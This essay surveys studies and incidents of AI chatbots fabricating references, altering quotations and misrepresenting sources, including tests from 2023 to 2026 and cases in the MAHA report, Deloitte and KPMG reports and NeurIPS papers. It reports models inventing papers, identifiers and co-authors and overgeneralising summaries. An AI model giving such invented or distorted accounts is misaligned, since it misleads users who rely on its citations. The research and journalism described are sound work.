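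The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026) reports that researchers at Notre-Dame in Paris trained a system to transcribe 14,600 pages of medieval Latin. It recognises between 88% and 94% of characters correctly. If the errors fell at random, it would get a five-letter word right between 53% and 73% of the time. That is too unreliable for quotation but often good enough for finding the right page, which a historian can then read. Julie Claustre, who leads the project, said that transcribing the pages by hand would take several decades. Another project is transcribing 10 million pages of Hebrew manuscripts.

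These systems work from an image of a document, whereas Gemini could draw only on its training for Francis Beaton's will. Willison (2025) makes the same distinction about the historian Benjamin Breen's early chatbot experiments. Breen gave the models original sources, so evidence that models recall historical facts poorly did not count against his results.

The most striking progress in 2026 was in codebreaking. Carter Church, an AI engineer who knew little about ciphers or the period, took six hours to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals using GPT-6 Astra. The letter gives the positions of French and allied troops. Church then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify the solution. Tomokiyo said in October that people using AI had solved most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September. A fellow codebreaker told him, "I feel useless,"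 and Tomokiyo himself had mixed feelings about how easy it seemed.

Claude Fable 5.1 solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. The security specialist Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, attributes such results to AI's strength at tasks that require a lot of searching and testing. A wrong key usually turns a long message into gibberish, so the model can discard it and try another. Gemini had no comparable test for its reference numbers, because a wrong one looks just like a right one until somebody checks the catalogue.

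Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, likewise thinks that models do best on problems whose solutions people can clearly prove or disprove. He used GPT-6 Astra to identify, apparently for the first time, a French alchemical text that Isaac Newton had freely translated into Latin. He also gave it a supposedly coded book by the Elizabethan scholar John Dee. Astra's answer was that the book was almost entirely nonsense syllables and contained no code, so a current model can answer that there is nothing to find. Breen finds this answer sensible, but it is harder to confirm than a decoded message.

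Astra also broke a German army message of 10 July 1941, encrypted with the Enigma machine, that had resisted earlier attempts. It appears to have found an online note about related radio messages in the German federal archives. Frode Weierud, a historian of cryptology, checked the two archival file references that Astra gave, and both were correct. But the files were not on his website, where the note had appeared, and Astra mentioned a private collection that he could not identify. In September, Weierud and his colleagues were still going through Astra's logs to find out where it had got the files.

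## Do chatbots still invent references? The 2023 test and its repeats

Frode Weierud could confirm two of GPT-6 Astra's references by looking them up, but two references are too few to show how often a model invents them. Measuring that requires making the same kind of request many times and looking for every work the model cites. Walters and Wilder (2023) did this with two versions of ChatGPT in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, and researchers still use their result as a baseline. Two other tests, in the autumn of 2026, produced results that seem to conflict at first. The newest models rarely made up a reference in a Stanford test, while one model made up nearly all of its references in a test led from Columbia University.

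### Student essays on 42 topics

Walters, a librarian, and Wilder, a sociologist, chose topics typical of first-year writing courses at American universities, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. In the first week of April 2023, they told GPT-3.5 (the free version of ChatGPT) and GPT-4 (the paid version) to act as an academic researcher and write a paper of about 2,000 words on each topic, with at least five scholarly sources. All 84 papers were shorter than requested, and together they listed 636 references.

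The two researchers looked for each work in Google Scholar, PubMed, library catalogues, publishers' websites and elsewhere. They counted it as real if an existing work matched or nearly matched both its title and author, so a real article credited to the wrong journal was an error but not a fabrication. Before they counted an article as fabricated, they also checked the journal issue in which it should have appeared.

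| Type of work | Fabricated by GPT-3.5 | Fabricated by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 73% of 128 | 18% of 255 |
| Books | 23% of 78 | 8% of 126 |
| Book chapters | 70% of 10 | 70% of 23 |
| Websites | 50% of 6 | 10% of 10 |
| All | 55% of 222 | 18% of 414 |

The GPT-3.5 figure was no fluke. Six earlier studies had checked 732 of ChatGPT's references between them and found 51% fabricated.

Walters and Wilder found errors, most often in the year, volume or page numbers, in 43% of GPT-3.5's real references and 24% of GPT-4's. Only about 26% of all GPT-3.5's references, and 62% of GPT-4's, were therefore both real and correct.

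The fabricated references looked genuine because most of their parts were real. Only 2% of the invented articles were attributed to a journal that didn't exist. David Smerdon, an economist at the University of Queensland, published a good example of a fabricated reference early in 2023. He asked ChatGPT for the most cited economics paper of all time, and it gave "A Theory of Economic History" by Douglass North and Robert Thomas, in the *Journal of Economic History*, 1969.

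| Part of the reference | Where it really belongs |
|---|---|
| Douglass North and Robert Thomas | Two economic historians who did write together, including a well-known article of 1970 with another title |
| "A Theory of Economic History", 1969 | A book by the economist John Hicks |
| *Journal of Economic History* | A real journal, which published no such article |

A program that looked up only the title would find Hicks's book and might accept the reference, so it should check the author too. A link doesn't guarantee that a reference is real either, since GPT-3.5 supplied one for 18% of its fabricated references but only 5% of its real ones.

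Five of the 84 "literature reviews" also described studies that nobody had carried out, with invented methods and results, including correlation coefficients and *p* values in one review.

### The Stanford repeat

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on newer models, using the original set-ups. They tested 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For references, they reused the 2023 prompts. Recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated a reference, though some of the others still did. Turner (2026), in a commentary also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets these results as showing that the leading models never or almost never fabricate references.

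The Stanford pair fitted a trend line to each finding to see how the effect changed with a model's release date. If the line fell to a fifth of the original effect or less by the end of September 2026, they called the finding "expired". Fabricated references were among the 22 findings that expired. Another 17 weakened, eight persisted and three grew stronger. An expired finding can still have up to a fifth of its original effect, and some individual models can still show it strongly. If the effect is simply the share of fabricated references, the cut-off for a finding of 55% would be 11%.

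This is the fairest evidence of progress, because the task stayed the same while the models changed. But the task is easy, since thousands of real works deal with Stonehenge or Brexit and the model may cite any of them. Queen and Zou classed the findings about hallucinations on niche subjects and invented software package names as weakened, not expired, so models may still do worse on a narrow topic.

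### A missing reference in a medical paper

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a much narrower task in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked a model to supply its title, authors, journal, year and identifier. The identifier could be a DOI or the paper's number in PubMed, the main index of medical literature. The 26 models dated from March 2023 to May 2026 and gave 24,518 usable responses.

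The team searched four indexes for each title and sorted the responses without help from a language model. In 55.4% of responses, the title matched no paper. Another 30.9% gave a real paper with an identifier that led to it, and 12.0% gave a real paper without a correct identifier. One of these had the exact title of a heart study but the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. In the remaining 1.7%, the model declined to answer.

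Fabrication rates ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model from the French company Mistral. The overall rate of 55.4% is almost the same as GPT-3.5's in 2023, but only by coincidence. It is an average across old and new, large and tiny models, and a different choice of models would have given a different number.

Models that found real papers often got the authors wrong, typically by giving the correct first author and inventing the rest.

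| Model | Real paper with a correct identifier | Authors right in those references |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.4% | 21.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall record, getting every detail right in 54.6% of its responses. Inventing co-authors is a smaller fault than inventing a paper, because a reader can still find the work by its title. But it deprives real researchers of credit, and a program that matches references by author name may flag a genuine paper as fabricated.

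### Why the two tests disagree

The prompts account for much of the gap. A model writing an essay can leave out a paper it can't cite correctly and cite another. Topaz and colleagues prevented this by fixing the sentence that the reference had to support. They had also picked 50 of the 69 passages because the published reference was itself a fabrication. Some of those sentences may have no suitable paper to support them, in which case the best answer would be a refusal.

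The team included those 50 passages to see whether the same text would lead the models to fabricate a reference again. It did, but they seldom produced the same reference. The new titles were not much like the published ones, and the identifiers almost never matched, so the models were evidently making up new references instead of repeating ones from their training.

Chatbots also invent references more often on obscure subjects. In an earlier study by Linardon and colleagues, GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder, in which people fixate on an imagined flaw in their appearance. This fits the explanation that chatbots hallucinate more about rare facts, since depression has an enormous literature.

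Size also mattered, since among different-sized models from the same developer, the smallest always named the fewest real papers. The smallest of Alibaba's three Qwen3 models named a real paper with a correct identifier in 0.9% of responses, and the largest in 12.9%. But small and old models don't fully explain the results, because the five models released in 2026 still fabricated references 35.3% of the time. Queen and Zou included models up to four months newer, but it would be surprising if four months made the whole difference.

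Access to search is probably more important. Topaz and colleagues switched it off, so each model had to produce titles and eight-digit PubMed numbers from its training alone. Few people who use a leading chatbot for research now have to do without search. If any of the Stanford models could search, that would explain part of their better results. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay writes that invented references no longer seem to be a serious issue at his institution, now that most systems search the web. But he adds that search can also bring them back, because Google Scholar creates entries for references in papers' bibliographies that it can't match to a document. A fabricated work can gather citations there, and a chatbot that searches may treat it as real.

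The ranking of the models depends on whether refusals are counted. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests, on the grounds that it couldn't supply reliable details. Of the references it gave, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never declined, and 13.0% of its responses were fabricated. Opus is still safer for a user who would paste in any reference without checking it, since a refusal sends that person to a library database. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only other model that declined more than 3% of the time.

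The scoring rules probably matter least. Walters and Wilder searched widely and accepted near-matches, while the Columbia team relied on four indexes and required the title to be at least 90% similar. The Columbia team would therefore count a real paper with a badly garbled title as fabricated. But the indexes found 548 real works from outside biomedicine, so they can't have missed much.

Running both sets of prompts on the same models, with search on and off, would show how much each of these differences contributes. Until someone does that, the two results are best read as describing different uses of chatbots. A student who asks a leading model for an essay on a familiar subject will now see few invented references, but a researcher who asks a model without search to fill a particular gap in a specialised paper should expect them.

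### An audit of cheaper models

Naser (2026) collected 69,557 references from ten models for *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, covering structural engineering, climate, biomedicine and AI. The share of hallucinated references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the ten models were small and inexpensive, and the study did not include the leading models of the time.

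Haiku's last place is surprising, since it left most questions unanswered in AA-Omniscience. But models in that test are told to abstain when unsure, whereas someone who asks for a list of references gives no such instruction, and a blank list looks like a failure to help. Haiku 4.5 also did worse than its predecessor, Haiku 3.5, which had a rate of 48.8%.

Naser's rates are probably too high. A program scored each reference out of 100 on how well its title, authors and year matched a database, and only references scoring 80 or more counted as real. A model with web search then checked a sample of 75 references that had scored between 65 and 79, and classified 71 as genuine. It also identified 8 real works among 75 references that the program had classed as hallucinated. Naser calls the rates conservative because of these errors, but failing to count real references as real inflates the rates.

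The audit is more useful for comparing prompts. All ten models fabricated more when asked for "recent and influential" work than when asked for "seminal and foundational" work, probably because recent work has been cited less. Naser also found that when at least three models named the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time, which gives researchers an easy way to screen a list. This method favours famous papers, which a researcher is likely to know already.

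*GhostCite*, a 2026 preprint, reported an even wider range, which the consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026) gives as 14.23% to 94.93% across 13 models. With ranges this wide, a single "hallucination rate for AI references" means very little.

In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, five graders each asked ChatGPT-5 for references on 70 recommendations from American guidelines for orthopaedic surgeons. Of the 2,736 references it gave, 7.13% were fabricated, but only 49.34% were correct in every detail. The PubMed number was wrong in 37% and the title in 31%. Only 28 of the 350 answers had a reference list with no errors.

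### Web addresses from research agents

Many people now give such work to a "deep research" agent, a system that runs a series of searches and writes a long report with links. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses in answers from two such agents and eight models with ordinary search. They called an address hallucinated if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By that definition, 3.0% to 13.3% of the addresses were hallucinated.

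The definition can make a system look worse than it is, because the archive does not have a copy of every page. Still, it separates links that once worked from links that were invented, which give a user the same error message. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's agent had once led to real pages, but none of those from four other OpenAI models had.

Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents hallucinate addresses more often than models with ordinary search (10.7% against 4.8%). The agents' figure depends largely on Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which produced nearly three-quarters of their addresses and had the highest rate of all, 13.3%. OpenAI's agent, at 3.5%, had a lower rate than six of the eight search models.

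The fault was easy to repair in three models once the team gave them a small program that tests whether an address works and let them correct their own answers. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, ran the same program but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged.

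### Why published rates run behind

The 3% to 13% range was published in April 2026, but it comes from models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025. Such delays are normal. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications, many of them medical, that compared or evaluated language models. The median age of the newest model in each was 474 days at publication. A typical study published on 1 December 2026 would therefore have tested nothing newer than August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.

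Most of the delay comes before peer review. In the journal articles with usable dates, the newest model tested was a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took a further 137 days. Preprints tested models with a median age of 218 days. Of the publications from 2026, 97% appeared after the developer had released a successor to the newest model tested.

Turner gives the example of a PLOS One article from April 2026 which reported that doctoral students outperformed generative AI on some kinds of exam question, but the AI was GPT-4o, from May 2024. The computer scientist Mark Finlayson said in Axios's *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life". Most of the findings that Queen and Zou tested had disappeared or shrunk substantially within 15 months of publication.

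A newer model isn't necessarily better at references, as Haiku 4.5 shows. Age doesn't explain the high rates from Columbia either, since that team tested models only a few months old. With any of these studies, it helps to check which models were tested before looking at the percentage. An old rate may also describe a model that some people still use. In August 2023 GPT-4 cost $20 a month, so anyone on the free version had the model that invented 55% of its references.

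### Real papers that don't support the claim

Topaz and colleagues checked whether a paper existed but not whether it supported the passage, so they could not count unsupported citations. Mike Caulfield, in *Differences in link hallucination and source comprehension across different large language models*, describes a claim that cited a real 14-month trial of treatments for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and severely misrepresented it. The trial had compared closely supervised medication, behavioural therapy and a combination of the two with ordinary care in the community. Children in ordinary care usually took stimulants too, at lower doses. Anyone who assumed that this group had no treatment would misread the results, and confirming that the reference and link were real would not reveal the mistake.

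The largest medical test of this error is SourceCheckup, which Kevin Wu, Eric Wu, James Zou and colleagues published in Nature Communications in 2025. They put 800 medical questions to seven models and asked for sources. A language model then split each answer into statements, retrieved the cited pages and judged whether they supported each statement, checking about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that their sources did not fully support. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements lacked support.

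In these results, an "unsupported" claim is one that the linked source doesn't back up, though it may still be true. For example, a chatbot's answer may include the correct claim that a drug causes drowsiness but link to a page that never mentions it, so the patient can't verify the claim there. The rate for whole answers depends on their length, because a longer answer has more claims that could be unsupported.

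Search improved GPT-4o's results but didn't solve the problem, and research agents also make citation errors. In *DeepTRACE* (2025), Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues at Salesforce tested AI search engines and deep research agents and found that 40% to 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system.

A model can also misrepresent a paper it has been given to summarize. In Royal Society Open Science in 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee reported on 4,900 summaries that ten models had written of scientific texts. They looked for three ways a summary could draw broader conclusions than the original: dropping the limits on who was studied, so that a result about some patients became one about patients in general; changing "the treatment was effective" to "the treatment is effective"; and turning a finding into advice that the researchers had not given.

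Three of the models, DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation compared with human experts' summaries of the same articles. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Models overgeneralised about twice as often when told to avoid inaccuracies as when simply asked for a summary.

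Scientists often switch from past to present tense in their own abstracts, and that alone would mislead few readers. But leaving out the limits on who was studied can harm patients, for example if a doctor gives an elderly patient a drug that researchers tested only on younger adults.

A small test from November 2026 shows that errors in current tools have shifted from invented references towards misquotation and misattribution. For *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), researchers had Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's NotebookLM review a field for which they had assembled 102 articles. Every article the tools named in the scored searches and finished reviews exists, but NotebookLM altered seven quotations and attributed some material to the wrong source. In one search that the researchers excluded from scoring, NotebookLM also reported an article that doesn't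 exist, with a DOI belonging to an unrelated paper.

Claude cited 79 articles, including all 18 that the researchers considered substantial, while Codex cited 27, including 13 of the 18. One expert reviewer ranked Claude's review first but said its length gave it "more opportunities to get it wrong". The other preferred Codex's. The paper relates NotebookLM's altered quotations to a finding by Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) that models changed the meaning of a text even when asked only to correct its grammar.

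### Whether this error now matters more

For someone using a leading model with search, unsupported statements are probably now more common than invented references. Such a model seldom invents a work on a familiar subject, while the best system in SourceCheckup left nearly a third of its statements unsupported by the sources it cited. The SourceCheckup figure comes from models that are now old, and no test has measured both errors in the same answers from the leading models of late 2026. The November comparison comes closest, but it covers only three tools and one field.

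People also misrepresent sources. In 2025, Christopher Baethge and Hannah Jergas pooled studies of citation accuracy in medical journals and found that about 17% of citations misrepresented their source, roughly half of them seriously. A model that did as well as the average medical author would still misrepresent about one source in six. Human authors rarely invent sources, so an editor can still learn more about how someone wrote a paper from a fabricated reference than from a misrepresented one.

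A single fabricated reference is also a worse fault than a single unsupported citation, because the reader has no source to check the claim against. Fabricated references remain common in answers from small models or without search and, as later audits found, in published papers.

The two errors differ most in how much work it takes to find them. A program can look up fifty titles in seconds, and a person then needs to examine only those without a match. Checking whether the papers support the claims means comparing fifty claims with fifty papers, some behind paywalls. SourceCheckup automates that comparison, and its verdicts agreed with a panel of doctors about 88% of the time. On a paper with fifty citations, it would differ from the doctors on about six, and readers wouldn't know which ones.

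## The MAHA report and other official and commercial reports

On 22 May 2025 the US government published a report on children's health that cited studies that did not exist and misdescribed real ones. Journalists exposed the errors within a week. By the following summer, they and others had found similar faults in reports by the consulting firms Deloitte and KPMG, and South Africa had withdrawn a draft policy on AI.

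### What the report was for

In February 2025 President Donald Trump set up the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, chaired by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Establishes the Make America Healthy Again Commission* (2025) gave it 100 days to assess what is known about chronic disease in children and 180 days to write a strategy based on that assessment, so an error in the assessment could end up in policy. The commission finished the assessment in 98 days, according to the health department's press release, *MAHA Commission Unveils Landmark Report Exposing Root Causes of Childhood Chronic Disease* (2025). The assessment had 73 pages and 522 footnotes.

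### The studies that did not exist

On 29 May, *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist*, by Emily Kennard and Margaret Manto on the news site NOTUS, reported that seven of the cited sources did not appear to exist. Kennard and Manto searched for the titles, followed the links, looked in the journal issues where the articles should have been and contacted the supposed authors.

One reference credited the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes with a paper on teenagers' mental health during the pandemic, in *JAMA Pediatrics*. Its DOI link did not work, and the paper was not in the cited issue. Keyes does study the subject, but she said she and her colleagues had not written the paper. Two more references were supposed to show that drug advertising had led to more prescriptions of antidepressants and attention deficit drugs for children. Neither article was in its journal's table of contents.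 Robert Findling's university confirmed that he had not written the one credited to him.

A fourth reference, on steroids for asthma, named Harold Farber, a children's lung specialist, as first author. He denied writing it or ever working with the listed co-authors. The reporters searched Google for the exact title, and the only result was the MAHA report.

In *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report*, published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Tuquero (2025) counted only four nonexistent papers among the seven problem references and wrote that the other three misrepresented real papers. NOTUS had described four invented papers in detail and discussed three misused studies separately, so Tuquero may have combined the two lists. NOTUS's count of seven nonexistent sources is probably right, since the White House replaced all seven.

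### The real studies that did not fit

The commission cited a review to support the claim that therapy alone works at least as well as psychiatric medicine. Joanne McKenzie, a statistician who worked on the review, told NOTUS that it had compared antidepressants only with each other and with a placebo. Mariana Figueiro said the commission had cited her study of college students as evidence about children's sleep, drawn inaccurate conclusions from it and named the wrong journal. The commission also made a small error in dating a rise in antipsychotic prescriptions to 1993–2009, when the study covered 1995–2005.

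These unsupported citations are weaker evidence of AI use than the invented papers are, because human authors often misrepresent real sources too.

### The traces of ChatGPT

The Washington Post found the string "oaicite" in some of the report's web addresses. ChatGPT users have seen the same string in its output. The Post's article, which the Daily Herald carried as *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*, calls the string a definitive sign of AI. The string is strong evidence that someone used ChatGPT to collect at least some of the sources. It doesn't prove that ChatGPT invented the seven missing ones, and in one case it was attached to a genuine article about baby formula.

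The other signs the Post found are weaker evidence of AI use. At least 37 footnotes appeared more than once and at least 21 links were dead, but both faults are common in reports written without AI. More unusually, two references to the same *U.S. News & World Report* article listed different authors, neither of whom had written it or appeared to work for the publication.

Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, blamed "formatting issues" and said they did not negate the MAHA report's substance. She said she couldn't comment on whether the health department had used AI, and the department did not say whether it had, according to NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Has Been Updated to Replace Citations That Didn’t Exist*.

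### What the revised version changed

The White House replaced the seven references within hours, and NOTUS later counted at least 18 that had changed. The table shows what happened to five of the claims.

| Claim in the first version | First source | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25% of adolescents reported anxiety symptoms and 15–20% depressive symptoms | Nonexistent paper | New source, which gives 21% and 17% |
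| Drug advertising leads parents to ask for antidepressants inappropriately | Nonexistent paper | Softer wording, with a 2006 study of data from 1994–2001 |
| 25–40% of mild asthma cases are overprescribed | Nonexistent paper | Percentages removed; Farber's real study of one Texas programme added |
| Therapy works as well as medicine, or better | Real review that did not test therapy | An overview of research on adults |
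| School recess has declined since the 1970s | Real study, wrong authors and journal | Details corrected, but the study does not measure a decline |

The new sources exist, but several still don't support the claims they are cited for. Pim Cuijpers, the psychologist who wrote the overview, told NOTUS that treatments for depression work differently in adolescents, so his research on adults could not be applied to them. Farber had already said it would take "a tremendous leap of faith" to generalise from his Texas data. After the revision he objected again, because doctors prescribe too little for some asthma patients and too much for others.

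The White House also hid its corrections, whereas a journal would have published a correction notice. A version posted earlier that week had noted five changes in the footnotes, but on 29 May officials stopped marking changes and deleted the earlier notes. Reporters could follow the revisions only because the Wayback Machine had saved copies.

### Deloitte's reports in Australia and Canada

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had commissioned from Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report reviewed the computer system that helps penalise unemployed people who miss obligations such as appointments. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed errors in the report and alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025).

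Deloitte's report cited books and articles that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court case about an unlawful welfare debt. Deloitte attributed the quotation to "Justice Davis", at paragraphs 25 and 26. The judge's name was Davies and, according to emails released by DEWR (2025), her order had no paragraphs with those numbers.

Deloitte explained part of what happened in a letter released by Australia's Department of Finance (2025). Near the end of the project, its staff gave AI tools their source list and draft citations and asked them to "complete and format" the citations. A model asked to complete a citation may invent whatever is missing. The staff also used AI to shorten a summary of the court case. One of the tools ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

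The letter, dated 2 September, states that staff reviewed the AI output but missed some errors. Deloitte (2025) apologised on 14 October and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the review itself fell short of the firm's rules.

Deloitte refunded A$97,587, less than a quarter of the fee, according to Senate hearing figures cited in the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). DEWR published a corrected version in October 2025 but had to replace that too in February 2026, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*.

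In November 2025 The Independent, a Canadian news site, found fabricated references in another Deloitte report, a ten-year plan for hiring health workers in Newfoundland and Labrador. The province had paid C$1.6 million for the report (*Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*). Deloitte cited an invented article, "The cost-effectiveness of local recruitment and retention strategies for health workers in Canada", on the costs and benefits of recruiting within the province instead of overseas, according to CTV News. Other references credited real researchers with papers they had not written (Fortune, 2025).

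Deloitte said it "firmly stands behind the recommendations", according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. The province asked the firm to review its own entire report. The local accounting regulator opened an investigation after a resident complained, but in 2026 FIPA, a Canadian freedom of information group, reported that the regulator would not investigate after all.

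### KPMG's report on AI

KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* in October 2025. The report gave examples of companies using agentic AI, which means systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. In June 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and checking references, published its examination of the report's 45 references.

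GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* judged five of the references accurate. Another 28 had a wrong title or other errors but could be matched to a real source, and 12 were too vague to identify. GPTZero calls many of the garbled references hallucinations, but it sells a checking tool and has a commercial interest in that label. Few if any were fabricated like those in the MAHA report, because a reader could usually find a real web page behind them.

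The claims had more serious problems. GPTZero could identify 33 of the sources, and found that 14 did not support the example they accompanied, seven supported it partly and 12 supported it fully. One example, about a Japanese railway's AI agents, cited a 2019 press release that didn't mention AI. The grading is uneven, though. GPTZero marked one source down to partial support only because it thought a human researcher would not have chosen such a poor one.

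The organisations described in KPMG's report provided better evidence. The bank UBS told the Financial Times that the claims about its AI agents were "factually incorrect", according to International Accounting Bulletin. Swiss Federal Railways said the account of its system was inaccurate, and Transport for London said the claim about its system was misleading. KPMG took the report down while reviewing how it had been produced. By then trade publications had repeated some of the report's claims, and GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing it.

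A month earlier EY, another large accounting firm, had withdrawn a report on loyalty schemes. One investigation found that up to 60% of the report's references were hallucinated, according to AB magazine (2026).

### South Africa withdraws a policy draft

South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy on 25 March 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. The news outlet News24 then found that some of the policy's academic sources were fictitious. Acts Online's *Withdrawal of Draft National AI Policy* (2026) gives the number as at least six out of 67.

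The communications department first said the errors did not affect the policy's substance (African Insider, 2026). But on 26 April the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the whole draft, saying the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the policy's credibility (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). A notice in the official gazette of 12 June made the withdrawal formal (ITWeb, 2026).

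Withdrawing a draft is easier for a government than withdrawing a finished report, because nobody has acted on the draft yet. Still, Malatsi treated invented sources as a reason to doubt the rest of the document, while the American and Canadian governments left the people who had got the sources wrong to replace them.

### What a false source does to a conclusion

A claim with an invented source can still be true. The MAHA report's figures on teenagers' anxiety were close to those in a real survey, so the false reference did little to weaken that conclusion. The percentages for asthma drugs had no such support, and the White House removed them. The errors did the most damage in KPMG's report, which offered its examples as evidence that companies were already using AI agents. UBS denied the report's description of its system, so a better reference would not have fixed that example.

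Deloitte's Australian report is harder to judge. In the revised *Statement of Assurance* (2025), a companion document, Deloitte wrote that the corrections "in no way impact or affect" its findings. That is plausible for the findings about the computer system, which Deloitte based on the code, internal documents and interviews. It is less convincing for the legal discussion, where a court's exact words matter. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) reports that Rudge went further, saying nobody could trust the recommendations.

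Finding a real source afterwards can show that a claim is true, but not that the writers had reason to believe it when they made it. Experts who spoke to Law360 took the MAHA report's fake references as a sign that the administration may have settled on its conclusions first. The speed of the replacements fits that suspicion, but Deloitte's letter suggests that writers may instead start with real sources and let a chatbot corrupt the citations while tidying the list.

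### Checking before publication

Peer review might not have caught the invented papers, since reviewers concentrate on the argument rather than the reference list. A psychiatrist reviewing the MAHA report might well have objected to using research on adults to draw conclusions about children, but could easily have accepted an unfamiliar paper attributed to Keyes on a subject she studies.

Fact-checkers usually work for the author or publisher and compare each statement in a text with its sources. A checker could have opened the journal issue and found that the paper attributed to Keyes did not exist. But the checker might have accepted Farber's Texas study as evidence of a national problem, because the study did find overprescribing and fact-checkers are not normally experts on asthma.

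A client or official who reads a report before release may not check whether its references exist. On 1 July 2025, three days before the date on Deloitte's final report, a DEWR employee sent the firm a list of "formatting issues" that included broken links in eleven footnotes. Someone had evidently clicked on the links, but an invented book in the second footnote had no link and stayed in the report. After the errors became public, the department checked the references one by one and marked several "unable to find".

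Even a dedicated fact-checker can miss AI errors. Steven Rosenbaum used a fact-checker for his book *The Future of Truth*, but it still came out in May 2026 with false quotations produced by AI. Readers see only the errors that the checker missed, so they can't tell from the book how much the checking helped. Quotations also take a lot of work to verify, because someone has to find the exact words in a recording or text, or ask the speaker, rather than just confirm that the speaker exists and holds the opinion.

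## Fake references at NeurIPS 2025 and arXiv's penalty

Unlike the government and consulting reports, the papers at NeurIPS 2025 went through academic peer review, but some still cited works that do not exist. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the most prestigious meetings in AI, a field whose researchers publish much of their best work at conferences instead of in journals. It accepted about a quarter of the 21,575 papers submitted in 2025, after at least three specialists had reviewed each one.

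### GPTZero's list

In January 2026 GPTZero, the company that later examined KPMG's report, published a list of 100 faulty references from NeurIPS papers. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers. Their table covers 53 papers, 1.1% of those scanned, though their text also gives the number as 51.

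GPTZero's program searches the web and academic databases for each reference and flags it if it finds no match or only a partial one. *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a member of the company's machine-learning team then checks every flag by hand. GPTZero told Goldman that the tool is more than 99% accurate. Shmatko and colleagues make the narrower claim that it catches 99 out of 100 flawed references, and they concede that its rate of false positives is higher. The accuracy of the list therefore depends on the manual check by GPTZero's own employees.

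GPTZero also had a reason to find problems. Its article advertises its tool, and another leading AI conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), had just hired the company to check submissions. In May, GPTZero credited its own research with prompting arXiv's ban on careless authors. But the article lists all 100 references with a comment on each, so anyone can look them up.

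GPTZero says it found hundreds of such references and published the 100 it had confirmed, so the true total may be higher. But its definition includes real works cited with added or missing authors. One entry is a real paper on testing language models' reasoning, cited with two authors missing, one added and the wrong conference. At about 40 references per paper, which is typical in AI, the scanned papers would contain more than 190,000 references, so the published list is about one in 1,900.

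### The organisers' reply

The NeurIPS board told Goldman that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, the papers' content was "not necessarily invalidated". An author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked for BibTeX, a text format many scientists use to store references.

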